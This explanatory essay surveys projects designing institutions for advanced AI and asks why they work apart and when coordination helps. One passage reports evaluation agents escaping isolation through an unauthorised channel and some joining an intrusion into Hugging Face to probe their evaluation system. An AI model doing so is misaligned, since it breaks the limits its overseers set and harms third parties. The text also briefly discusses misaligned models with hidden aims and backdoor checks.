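# Coordination among projects designing institutions for a world with advanced AI

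## Institutional design for advanced AI and the projects doing it

Institutional design for advanced AI is the work of planning, testing and revising the rules and organisations that societies may need once AI systems do much of the world's intellectual work. It includes courts that hear disputes over the terms of agreements made by software, elections in which voters and campaigns both rely on AI, and international bodies that oversee the companies building the most capable systems. People in law, economics, computer science, philosophy and political science do this work, mostly in small teams with separate funders. Coordination among these teams means any arrangement that makes one team's choices depend on what the others are doing, such as swapping drafts or sharing a budget.

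In this field, an institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that shapes how people or AI agents (programs that pursue tasks on their own over many steps) deal with one another. Courts, markets and voting procedures are examples. In the talk *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield counts even an office conversation about whether a coworker should have left the milk out, because norms govern such conversations.

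"Advanced AI" here means AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including acting on their own for long periods. Some writers use a stricter definition. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* reserves "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for systems that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The choice of definition affects institutional design, because a retraining scheme that makes sense under the first definition may be useless under the second, where a human worker is almost never the cheaper option.

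### Three strands of work

One strand of this work adapts human institutions to AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI For Institutions* gathers ideas such as using online deliberation platforms to find out which topics matter to a public and to get people with opposed views talking productively. RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* describes an online event held in August 2026 on "reverse alignment", an agenda for reshaping institutions so that societies can use AI well. At the event, Galen Hines-Pierce proposed that labour systems use small portable credentials for particular skills, arguing that a degree describes a person at one point in time while AI keeps changing the tasks in a job.

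A second strand of work develops rules for populations of AI agents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with a case that shows why this work matters. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed their own conventions, which amounted to informal institutions that nobody had designed. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn more about the evaluation system.

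Rules that work on people may not work on AI agents, because human institutions depend heavily on lasting identity. People with a reputation to lose tend to behave, and a trader fined by a court cannot return as a different person. But an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent at will. Törnberg therefore wants an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for each agent, with records of what the agent did and which model it ran on.

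*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes using monitoring and sanctions to make bad conduct unprofitable on average, whatever an agent privately wants. In the simplest case, an agent that gains *g* from colluding and faces a penalty *s* with probability *p* does better to comply whenever *p* × *s* is greater than *g*. A "governance graph" sets out the rules in a form that outsiders can audit. The researchers have tried such graphs in simulated Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce and can push prices up by jointly producing less. The approach depends on catching capable agents often enough to deter them. The penalty also has to fall on something that survives when an operator deletes the agent and starts a copy, which is why Törnberg's identifiable operator matters here too.

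Other projects in this strand work on a larger scale. *Governance by Design* (2026) specifies sixteen institutions for an internet-wide society of agents, which it derives from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of the functions that any stable society must fill. The paper recommends this number on theoretical grounds and acknowledges that the case for it would be weaker if, for example, an agent ecosystem stayed cooperative and aligned with people while filling fewer than eight of the sixteen roles.

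The third strand creates bodies that govern AI development itself. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued early on, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, that international bodies could spread the technology's benefits and manage cross-border dangers. Proposals have multiplied since. Those listed in the literature review *Advanced AI governance* include licensing regimes, new domestic regulators, international research hubs and new treaties. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2026) reports a survey of 335 people in 65 countries that yielded 41 possible requirements for global governance and five supranational models.

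Some of these designs borrow from history. Forethought's preferred model for an international AGI project is Intelsat, the US-led venture that built the first global communications satellite network. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill finds the model attractive partly because Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped to bring other countries on board. Negotiations for permanent agreements opened after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. MacAskill would have any major new institution of this kind lapse unless its members reauthorise it.

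### Who is doing the work

The Meaning Alignment Institute works across the first two strands. Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe and Oliver Klingefjord founded it, and it has a network of more than 60 researchers, according to its *Pax Machina*. The work it lists includes a 2023 trial of a method for eliciting values, with 500 Americans, and a 2025 design for AI market intermediaries. It also produced the AGI Institutions Grid, a map of institutions that may need to exist. *Full Stack Alignment a Research Plan* calls the institute a small coordinating nonprofit, alongside a larger task force of researchers and policymakers elsewhere.

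Forethought, which researches the transition to very capable AI, mostly belongs to the third strand. Its *Our research* lists 83 items, on subjects from AI-enabled coups to rules for governments that deploy AI. The Collective Intelligence Project tries to bring public opinion into decisions about AI. According to the announcement for *Social Impact Evaluations of Frontier AI Models with Faisal Lalani*, the project has gathered views from more than 6,000 people in 70 countries and built Weval, a platform for testing models' effects on society.

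RadicalxChange works on democratic reform, data rights and labour, which all belong to the first strand. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, belongs to the second because it funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Metagov, a community of researchers and practitioners in online governance, has interests in both. In May, its weekly seminar hosted Klingefjord on *AGI Institutions Grid* (2026).

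University groups do much of the remaining work: Törnberg in Amsterdam, the Sapienza University of Rome and its partners on governance graphs, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on international arrangements. Researchers from different strands sometimes speak at the same event. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Lowe argued for building institutions for mixed societies of people and AI agents, and Oxford's Robert Trager presented a four-layered framework for governing advanced AI internationally.

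Only some of these groups were visibly active in late 2026. Forethought published new pieces in its *ForeWord* newsletter on 9 and 10 November, RadicalxChange was recruiting collaborators after its August event, and Törnberg's paper dates from November. The dated public records for the Meaning Alignment Institute and Metagov end at about the middle of the year, but for groups this small that is weak evidence of inactivity. Late-2026 activity is harder to confirm for the Collective Intelligence Project and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

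Very few people work in this field. *Aligning what?*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that 5 to 10 full-time staff work on aligning things other than the single AI system, such as AI-assisted institutions and AI economies. Another entry, *Aligning to context*, estimates about 5 for a related agenda. Both entries name Full-Stack Alignment, so adding the two estimates would count some people twice.

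### The case for aligning AI and institutions together

Most research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, considers one system and its operator or user at a time. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this research could succeed completely and still leave society worse off. For example, a recommendation engine tuned to keep people on a company's platform does exactly what the company asks, and users end up scrolling compulsively. The company in turn answers to investors. A user's wish for meaningful connection is measured as "engagement" by the engine, "daily active users" by the company and "quarterly revenue" by the market, and each measure loses part of what the user wanted. If only the engine were fixed, pressure from the company and the market would push it back toward maximizing engagement. The paper therefore argues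 for aligning the "full stack", meaning AI systems and the institutions around them, at the same time.

They give three reasons why the misalignment persists. First, incentives at one level distort values at another, as with the engine. Second, people never get to express some of their shared goals. School politics focuses on test scores, for example, so nobody gets to vote for schools that raise creative or well-rounded citizens. Third, renegotiating a bad arrangement, mainly through elections and regulation, takes years or decades, while the technology changes much faster.

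Edelman and colleagues make a more contestable claim, that these failures come partly from how developers and institutions represent what people value. The usual method is to rank preferences. A ranking can record that someone put career before family, but not whether they did so out of ambition or social pressure. The newer method is to describe values in plain text, such as an instruction to be helpful. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, that instruction could support giving them, refusing, or explaining only the concepts. Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", structured representations that limit what can count as a value but leave its content open, much as grammar limits how sentences are built but not what people can say with them.

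Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews participants about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. A participant who first cites a scriptural command may, on reflection, care that the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another. Those judgments form a graph, from which an algorithm picks the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

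Edelman and colleagues want to extend the approach to five areas:

- assistants that protect a user's considered values
- agents that understand social norms
- negotiation between agents
- markets that reward human benefit
- democratic regulation fast enough to keep up with AI

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second and does not depend on it. The recommendation engine looks like a problem of incentives at least as much as one of representation, because a company that understood its users' deepest values perfectly could still earn more by ignoring them. Edelman and colleagues address this with a market intermediary that would bargain for thousands of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much their customers' lives improved. The intermediary would depend on a measure of flourishing that suppliers would have a strong incentive to game, and Edelman and colleagues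 list how to build one that resists manipulation as an open question. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The 89% figure shows that people accepted a procedure, but whether a regulator or a platform would behave better if it used the results is untested.

If they are right, though, values have to stay intact as they pass from a person to an assistant, a company and a regulator. The teams designing for each level therefore need a common way of writing values down, which no team can achieve just by doing its own part well.

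### Forethought's list of projects

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, from March 2026, lists eight projects that somebody could set up, rather than starting from a single theory of what is wrong. They are ordered roughly by how excited Forethought is about them. The first is an independent organisation that would test the character of AI models, for instance their honesty and when they refuse requests, and hold developers to their own model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The third is a body that would check models for sabotage and backdoors. The last is a coalition of machine-learning researchers, something like an informal union, whose members would act together if a developer crossed agreed red lines.

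The fourth proposal, perhaps the one most purely about institutional design, is a new organisation that would broker deals with AI models that may be misaligned. The deals would give a model with hidden aims a reason to disclose them while it is still too weak to take over. The broker would have a policy of never lying to AIs, honour small deals publicly to build a reputation, and hold money in escrow. Two more proposals are for software tools, one set to improve public reasoning (such as trackers of pundits' past predictions) and the other to help with coordination (such as AI negotiators and confidential verification systems). The seventh is a space governance institute.

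The second item, automated macrostrategy, consists of training data, benchmarks and software that would help AI reason well about big strategic and philosophical questions. Forethought thinks that having this even three to six months earlier could matter a great deal, and lists designing governance structures as one of its uses. If that works, AI will do some of the design work in all three strands.

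Forethought says it has taken on character evaluation and space governance itself, and that it is much less confident about space than about the rest of the list. Its staff also disagree somewhat about which projects belong on the list and in what order. This information helps outsiders choose a project. The list leaves open how the projects would fit together, and they overlap. The character evaluator, the security assessor and the researchers' coalition would each press developers about what goes into a model spec, possibly with different demands.

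### Three teams and four degrees of coordination

Teams that seem to have nothing in common can work on overlapping problems. Suppose Team A designs a credential that proves an online participant is human. Team B designs an AI-assisted citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents deliberate on a policy while software summarises the discussion. Team C drafts rules under which AI agents can sign contracts. All three depend on how the identity of a person or an AI agent is established.

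The teams' natural answers conflict. Team A is worried about surveillance, so it lets people prove they are human without revealing anything else. Team B also needs to know that each participant lives in the city and holds only one seat. Team C needs the name of someone a court can pursue when an agent breaks its contract, so it can't use a credential that hides names. None of the teams has planned for a resident who sends an agent to the assembly in their place. Several discussion groups at the RadicalxChange event independently asked how to keep an agent faithful to the person it represents, and RadicalxChange reports that no one had a full answer.

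Fragmentation is the name for this state, in which projects duplicate work, leave gaps or produce designs that do not fit together because they take no account of one another. Coordination can reduce it to four different degrees:

1. **Sharing information.** Team A tells the others that its credential proves humanity and nothing else. This counts as coordination only if somebody changes a plan as a result.
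2. **Dividing the work.** Team A takes on identity for all three, and B and C stop building their own checks. They save months, and they now depend on A to deliver.
3. **Making designs compatible.** The teams agree on a common format, perhaps a credential with optional fields for residence and for the person who answers for an agent. Each keeps control of everything else.
4. **Deciding or paying jointly.** One committee or one budget covers all three, and can rule that identity comes first, or that the assembly waits.

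Teams don't have to go through these degrees of coordination in order. A funder could pay for all three projects without anyone checking whether the designs fit together, and two teams could adopt the same format without sharing money. But deeper coordination does spread mistakes further. If Team A's credential turns out to be easy to forge, Team B can carry on with its own check if it had only read about the credential, but has to stop if it had given up that check.

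## Why the projects work apart

The three imaginary teams could have discovered that their ideas about identity clashed by talking for an afternoon, but real projects have reasons not to talk. Their members come from different disciplines, get little credit for working on someone else's design, and disagree about where AI is heading. They rarely have a client who needs their designs to fit together, and each would gain too little from a shared service to pay for it alone. Nobody appears to have measured how much these obstacles matter in institutional design for advanced AI, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as AI safety, machine learning and economics.

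### Disciplines

Researchers in different disciplines ask different questions about the same rule, such as one that fines the operator of an AI agent for price-fixing. An economist who works on mechanism design (designing rules that lead self-interested participants to a chosen outcome) wants a proof that complying is each firm's best response. A lawyer asks which court can impose the fine and on what evidence. A political theorist asks what would justify the rule to the people who live under it, and a computer scientist wants to see it work in a simulation. Each can publish an answer in places the other three would not think to look, and reviewers in one discipline may not count another's answer as a result.

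The social sciences are split too. Törnberg draws on institutional political economy, which studies how rules sustain cooperation, and on social epistemology, which studies how groups reach reliable judgments. A group can cooperate well and still reinforce a shared error, so a designer trained in only one of these traditions may miss a failure that is basic knowledge in the other.

The best data on this kind of separation come from AI safety (roughly, keeping capable systems under control) and AI ethics (fairness, accountability and present harms). In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 at twelve conferences, then linked authors who had written together. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same field. Chains of up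 to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people hold the camps together, and that the camps would drift apart without them. The best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers also had a mixed record by the same keyword scoring. The camps do keep apart, but less than the headline figure implies.

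In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) argues that better coordination is the wrong thing to ask for because the basic concepts to coordinate around are still missing. He points out that "AI safety" has at least four meanings: getting systems to pursue the intended goals, testing them for dangerous capabilities, engineering reliable products, and designing governance institutions. As a precedent, he cites nuclear strategy, where the RAND Corporation and affiliated researchers took about fifteen years to work out ideas such as second-strike capability.

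But Wallsten attributes RAND's achievement to sustained interdisciplinary work, and he complains that today's research groups are fragmented and depend on short grant cycles. That separation may well be why the concepts are missing, in which case his diagnosis is closer to the usual one than he suggests.

There is some evidence that the disciplines are mixing. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a statistical study of publications, found growing interdisciplinary interest in AI governance and notable contributions from multidisciplinary journals. But researchers can publish in the same journal without using each other's work. It would be stronger evidence against this explanation if teams of computer scientists ignored each other's designs as often as they ignore the lawyers'.

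### Credit

A researcher who spends a year designing a new voting procedure gets a paper and has more to show a hiring committee than one who spends it finding out why someone else's procedure fails, or making that procedure work with a third team's credential. Proposals therefore accumulate faster than tests of them. Törnberg notes a similar imbalance in scientific publishing, where academic rewards favour producing research over reviewing it.

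Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how this works in machine learning. One paper introduced an optimizer, an algorithm for training models, that seemed to beat the standard one because the paper compared it with a badly tuned version. The researcher who discovered this documented it only on Twitter, saying that the community would not value a publication about it. In another case, a published critique drew 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes. A critique with few citations may also just be less important than the original.

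Replications made up 0.1% of articles in the top 50 economics journals between 1974 and 2014, according to an LSE blog post (2018). Mechanism design is a branch of economics, so this finding is fairly directly relevant to institutional design.

When the Meaning Alignment Institute sought donations for an online publication of institutional proposals, it warned that proposals are easy to get but sharp responses on a deadline are harder. It plans to pay for responses. If paid critics deliver, the shortage of responses was probably due to a lack of incentives; otherwise, there may be too few people with the time and expertise to write them.

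Incentives can change. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced the first official track for reproducibility studies at the conference, one of the largest in machine learning. The organisers, who began with a small community challenge in 2018, say that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such work. The new track gives researchers credit for checking others' results, but it has no obvious benefit for someone who gets two designs to work together.

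Academic careers can't fully explain why the projects work apart, because Forethought and the Meaning Alignment Institute are not university departments and their staff don't need tenure. If such organisations reuse other people's designs no more than academics do, the explanation has to include what donors reward, and there is even less evidence about that.

### Premises about AI

People on different projects disagree about how fast and how far AI will change society, so they disagree about what seems worth designing. Someone who expects organisations to absorb AI slowly sees little need for Forethought's broker for deals with misaligned models, and may prefer to work on how regulators approve drugs.

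In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart this disagreement on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take bottlenecks such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. People who take only the potential seriously, whom they call technological determinists, expect superintelligence to eliminate the bottlenecks. Many AI chief executives hold this view, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower capability growth as the main way to keep society safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that AI fit around them.

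Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, centred on the resilience of society, with alignment as only one part. They have founded a nonprofit, STABL, to work from these views.

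Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. A determinist predicts that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptic's point and ask how drug testing could become faster, for instance what hinders testing by computer simulation. They say people at both extremes fail to pay close attention to such questions.

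Others reject the superintelligence framing more firmly, in work published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that a science-fiction dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate. It is hard to imagine them building on a design that starts from superintelligence.

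According to Kapoor and colleagues, the lack of thinking in their part of the chart has polarised the communities on either side. This is their own judgement, and they made it while announcing an organisation to fill the gap. The determinist label also does not fit institutional design well. Forethought expects superintelligence and designs institutions for it, so it evidently thinks institutions matter.

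Safety and ethics researchers disagree in a similar way about whether to prepare for future dangers or deal with present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other side. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as radical confrontation, meaning attempts to discredit the other side. Many of the disengaged papers may not reflect any division, since a paper that doesn't address the other field gets the lowest engagement score even if its topic gave it no reason to. Still, if differing premises keep these researchers apart, the effect is mostly that they don't address each other's work, and rarely that they try to discredit it.

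I doubt that premises are the main cause in institutional design.

The proposals on Forethought's list overlap even though they all come from one organisation with one outlook. Some designs are needed under either forecast. For example, companies that run online services will want to know whether they are dealing with a person. If teams working on that problem ignore each other, it is probably not because they disagree about superintelligence.

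### No client

Few design projects seem to have a client who can require their work to fit with another project's. Their work ends in a paper or a prototype, which can meet its own goals without connecting to any other project. By contrast, a city that commissions both a citizens' assembly and an online credential will notice if the credential can't show who lives in the city, and can withhold payment until that is fixed.

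The "CERN for AI" proposals, named after the European physics laboratory, may be an example. Wallsten cites a 2025 count of fourteen, with purposes ranging from shared computing infrastructure to international safety testing. The most detailed calls for 3,000 staff and a budget of €35 billion. All fourteen can coexist until a government sets out to build such a laboratory and has to choose among these purposes or combine them.

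India Stack shows that a state that wants the parts to connect can make them fit together, but that they may still serve some people badly. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes it as a set of layers for identity, payments, documents and signatures that any government agency, bank or developer can use. It brought financial services to hundreds of millions of people, but people could also lose their food ration or pension if an identity check failed.

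The evidence that clients are scarce is indirect. Weyl and colleagues say that the institutions needed to absorb AI receive only a tiny fraction of what goes into making it more capable. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that policy and governance had consistently been a low research priority at AI companies. Neither source counts commissions, and a company could buy designs without publishing any research on them.

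The Meaning Alignment Institute is a partial exception. It has worked with OpenAI on democratic mechanisms, and ARIA, a British government research agency, funds its core team's salaries. Funding salaries is different from ordering a working institution, but it shows some official interest. Such interest may not last. Wallsten notes that the US AI Safety Institute lost its original mission within eighteen months of its creation. The explanation would fail if projects that share a client were no more compatible than the rest.

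### Coordination as a public good

Suppose ten projects could all use a shared service, such as an up-to-date database of designs and test results. It costs $100,000 a year and is worth $20,000 a year to each project. Its total value is $200,000 a year, twice the cost. But a project that paid for the whole service would lose $80,000 a year, so none will pay for it alone.

If all ten projects split the cost equally, each pays $10,000 and comes out $10,000 ahead. But a public database is just as useful to a project that hasn't paid. If one drops out and the other nine cover its share, they pay about $11,100 each, while the dropout keeps the full $20,000 benefit. Up to four projects can drop out and still leave the rest better off, though with six payers each gains only about $3,300. With five payers the gain is zero, and with four each payer loses $5,000. Every project therefore has an incentive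 not to pay, but if too many hold out, nobody gets the database.

Coordination among design projects is often a public good, meaning that people can use it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. Somebody has to read everyone's drafts, keep the list current and notice when two formats clash, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Törnberg makes a similar point about AI agents, which may free-ride on resources that others provide.

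The example assumes that everyone knows what the service is worth. In practice, a project can't easily value a database that doesn't exist yet, and it has a reason to understate the value if its bill depends on the value it reports. The problem disappears, however, if one large project gains more than $100,000 by itself, or if the provider can exclude projects that don't pay, which is easier with a members-only workshop than with a public website.

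A funder that supports all ten projects also takes the full $200,000 into account and should be willing to pay for shared services. If this explanation is right, projects with a common funder should have more of these services than projects without one. If they don't, either the services are worth less than their advocates think or something else is preventing them.

### Measuring fragmentation

Citations are the easiest evidence to count. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares how often papers in a field cite that field with how often they would if citations were random. For example, if a third of all available papers are about language processing and 70% of language researchers' citations go to them, the ratio is 2.1. Between 2022 and 2024, the ratios for language processing, machine learning and computer vision were 2.1 to 2.7. Even these fields, which share many methods, have ratios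 above 2, so a ratio of about 2 among lawyers or mechanism designers working on AI would not be unusual.

Co-authorship shows who works together, but a single event can distort this measure in a field this small. The Meaning Alignment Institute's first workshop led to a position paper with more than 30 co-authors. Thirty co-authors make 435 pairs, so one paper could make a scattered field look tightly connected.

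Overlap of funders would show which projects someone could coordinate, but not whether anyone does. Reuse of designs is the most relevant measure. A researcher could check whether other teams had adopted, tested or extended each published credential, voting procedure or set of agent rules. This would be slow because much reuse isn't cited, so the researcher would have to read code and interview teams.

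No published study appears to have applied any of these measures to institutional design for advanced AI. The diagnosis therefore rests on participants' testimony, such as the Meaning Alignment Institute's statement that the work is scattered across separate journals and disciplines. These participants know the field well and may all be right, but each describes a gap that their own proposal would fill. The institute was raising money for a publication, Wallsten wants a new research institution, and Kapoor and colleagues were launching one.

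### Healthy variety in a young field

The projects' separation may not be a problem. New fields often start as scattered groups, and trying several approaches makes sense when nobody knows which will work. On this view, the projects will connect by themselves as the field grows.

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, offer a way to check. They studied co-authorship in nine fields and found that the number of links *E* grows with the number of authors *N* roughly as

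*E* = *c* × *N*^α

where *c* and α differ from field to field. The average number of links per author is 2*E*/*N*, so it rises with *N* whenever α is greater than 1. In quantum computing α was 1.22, which means that a tenfold increase in authors raised the average by about two thirds. At some point the separate clusters join into one that contains nearly everybody. Among the fields that Bettencourt and Kaiser had examined in this and earlier work, only cold fusion had an α of about 1. Its authors grew in number without becoming more connected.

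The number of authors at which a field's clusters joined varied widely, from 114 for the theory of cosmic inflation and 171 for quantum computing to 6,285 for sustainability science. Many separate clusters would be normal in a network the size of the Meaning Alignment Institute's, even for a field that later did well, so a single snapshot can't show whether this field will too. Several years of data might, if they showed whether newcomers link up with existing groups or form their own.

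Later work gives this test mixed support. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found the same joining-up across many fields in more than 189,000 articles. But *Scale-free identity* (2024) found that economic sociology, social network analysis and web science became denser without ever forming one large cluster. Institutional design, which also draws heavily on social science, could do the same without being unhealthy. According to *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations*, the large cluster in most fields exists from very early on and can seem to grow simply because the database covers more years.

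Checking citations would be a more direct way to tell variety from fragmentation. A team that knows the rival designs and has chosen a different one will normally cite them and give its reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the unhealthy case, where one field rediscovers another's concepts without citing or learning from it. Even useful variety has limits when designs must work together. Five competing ways to prove that someone is human could teach the field a lot, but an assembly that can read only one kind of proof will turn away everyone who has a different kind.

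## When coordination helps research and when it harms it

If coordination is a public good that nobody wants to fund, it matters how much good it would do. That depends on whether the projects would otherwise leave problems untouched, choose incompatible formats or all pursue the same approach, since coordination can help with each of these. But it also takes time and can make a group agree too soon. The evidence is again indirect and comes from arithmetic, simulations of scientists and publication records from other fields.

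### Untouched problems and clashing formats

Suppose *K* problems need work and *N* projects each pick one at random, without knowing what the others have picked. One project misses a given problem with probability 1 − 1/*K*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^*N*. The expected number of problems that somebody works on is therefore

*K* × (1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*N*)

If 40 projects each pick one of 40 problems independently and at random, they cover about 25.5 problems on average and leave 14.5 untouched. About 15 projects have a problem to themselves, and the other 25 share fewer than 11 problems. Adding projects closes the gap slowly. Eighty projects would still leave about five problems untouched, and it takes 146 to bring the expected number below one. The original 40 could cover every problem if each could see which ones were already taken.

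Real projects don't choose problems at random, and more problems go untouched when projects favor fashionable ones. If half of all the choices go to five of the 40 problems, the expected number left untouched rises to almost 20. But researchers do read each other's papers, and overlap is not always waste, since two teams that test the same voting procedure independently can catch each other's mistakes. The formula also assumes that somebody could list the 40 problems in advance and that all are equally worth solving. These are strong assumptions when the importance of a problem depends on a forecast about AI.

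Teams can cover every problem and still produce designs that don't work together, as with the credential that hid the names another team's contracts needed. If three teams each choose at random between two incompatible conventions, the second and third each have a one in two chance of matching the first, so all three match one time in four. Five teams all match one time in sixteen. For *m* teams and *c* conventions, the probability is (1/*c*)^(*m* − 1). So as a field adds teams, it tends to leave fewer problems uncovered, but the teams become less likely to all choose the same convention.

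Mismatches are easy to avoid if teams choose one after another, because later teams can copy the first. But the first team may have chosen badly, and by the time anyone notices, four other teams depend on its choice.

### Dividing teams between rival approaches

It can be a mistake for a coordinator to put everyone on the most promising approach, even when everyone agrees which approach that is. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) shows why with an imagined case of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. X-ray images give each chemist better odds than building models by guesswork, so every sensible chemist uses X-rays, and if the answer requires a model, nobody finds it.

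In one of his models, an approach with *n* people on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the most it can reach with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If *k* is the natural logarithm of 2, this becomes *p*(1 − 0.5^*n*), and each new arrival closes half of the remaining distance to *p*. Suppose four teams can work on approach A, where *p* is 0.6, or on approach B, where it is 0.3:

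| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.150 | 0.596 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.574 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.263 | 0.484 |

The fourth team adds less than 0.04 to A's chances but would add 0.15 to B's, so it does more good on the worse approach. The last column treats the two successes as independent. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that both approaches can't succeed, in which case the two chances add up and the splits of three to one and two to two tie at 0.675. His formula for the best number of teams on A, out of *N*, is

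*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

which gives 2.5 here, halfway between the two.

Competition for credit can lead teams to spread out without anyone ordering them to. Suppose the teams on a successful approach each have an equal chance of getting the credit. If all four work on A, each team's chance is 0.563/4, or 0.141. A team that moves to B has a 0.15 chance, so one moves. A second team would have only a 0.113 chance on B, compared with 0.175 if it stayed on A, so it stays. That leaves three teams on A and one on B, which is the best split in the table. Kitcher concluded that scientists who want prizes can sometimes serve their community better than scientists whose only motive is to pursue the theory most likely to be true.

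But a slightly lower ceiling for B would change the result. If it were 0.28 instead of 0.3, a lone team would expect 0.140 there and would stay on A, even though the community would do better with one team on B. Competition for credit has this effect for any ceiling between about 0.16 and 0.28. In these cases, a funder could help by paying for the neglected approach.

Teams also have to know where the others are. If all four notice at the same moment that B offers more credit and move to it, the chance of success falls to 0.281. Michael Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes his work with Ryan Muldoon criticising models of this kind, including later ones by Michael Strevens, because small changes to two of their assumptions undo the results. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects instead that the argument assumes a reported success is real, yet a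 system that rewards whoever is first gives nobody a reason to check.

Some approaches need a critical mass. One or two teams achieve little, progress speeds up as more join, and eventually extra teams stop helping. Kitcher gives a formula for this pattern too. Suppose that approaches A and B have maximum chances of success of 0.6 and 0.3, that each reaches its maximum with four teams, and that one, two or three teams take it 16%, 50% or 84% of the way. If all twelve teams are on A, each team's share of the chance of success is 0.6/12, or 0.05. A team that moved to B alone would have a share of 0.047, so nobody moves. But two teams that moved together would have 0.075 each, and others would then gain by following them, until eight were on A and four on B. The chance of at least one success would rise from 0.60 to 0.72.

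Kitcher's solution was a laboratory director who takes all the graduate students along. A funder who paid two teams to start on B would have the same effect without directing the other ten. I think this is the theory's best argument for active coordination, because well-informed, self-interested teams can't make this change one at a time.

### The time that links take

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 25 people form 300 pairs and 60 people, roughly the size of the Meaning Alignment Institute's network, form 1,770. If every pair talked for half an hour each quarter, each person would spend 12 hours a quarter talking in the smaller group and 29.5 in the larger one. Studies of projects that span several universities have directly measured the time and effort coordination takes, but this calculation is enough to show that everyone can't keep up with everyone else as a field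 grows.

A coordinator who talks to each of the 60 people needs only 60 links. This saves a great deal of time but gives the coordinator a lot of influence. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts. If everyone starts out equally reliable, groups whose members have equal numbers of contacts get closer to the truth than groups with a few very well-connected members. In two laboratory experiments, group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected people, as these models predict. If some people are more reliable than others, though, the group does better when the more reliable people have more contacts. A central coordinator is therefore less risky when passing on facts, such as who is working on what, than when passing on opinions about which design is best.

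### Agreeing too soon

The best-known argument that scientists can communicate too much comes from models that Zollman published in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains them with doctors who have an old drug that works half the time and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug currently looks better, sees how a batch of patients does, and updates on those results and the results of any colleagues they are in touch with. In the models, the new drug is actually better, but it works only 50.1% of the time.

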